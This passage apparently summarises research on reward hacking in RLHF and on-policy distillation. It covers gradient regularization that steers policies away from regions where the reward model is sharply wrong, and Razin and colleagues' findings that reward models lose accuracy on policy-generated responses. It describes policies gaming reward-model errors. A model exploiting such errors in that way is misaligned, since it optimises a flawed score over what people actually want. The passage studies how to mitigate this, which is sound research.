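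*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that a reward model is most likely to be wrong where small changes in a response produce large changes in score. It assumes that the true reward changes gradually between similar responses. If two nearly identical responses can differ by at most 0.5 in true reward but the reward model separates them by 3, its predicted preference probability is wrong by at least 0.33. The paper therefore steers the policy away from those regions, and it reports that resetting the reference policy does this implicitly and can improve RLHF. In distillation, the student would be trained to reproduce the false difference of 3. The argument doesn't cover errors that vary smoothly, such as a general preference for long answers.

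The teacher's accuracy also depends on which responses it scores. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained only on an existing dataset ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs from the policy being trained. Reward models with this weakness were poor teachers and tended to cause reward hacking. On-policy distillation carries the same risk because the teacher scores the student's own responses. Training the reward model only on the initial policy's responses raised its accuracy on them to 66% but lowered its accuracy on the original dataset to 63%.
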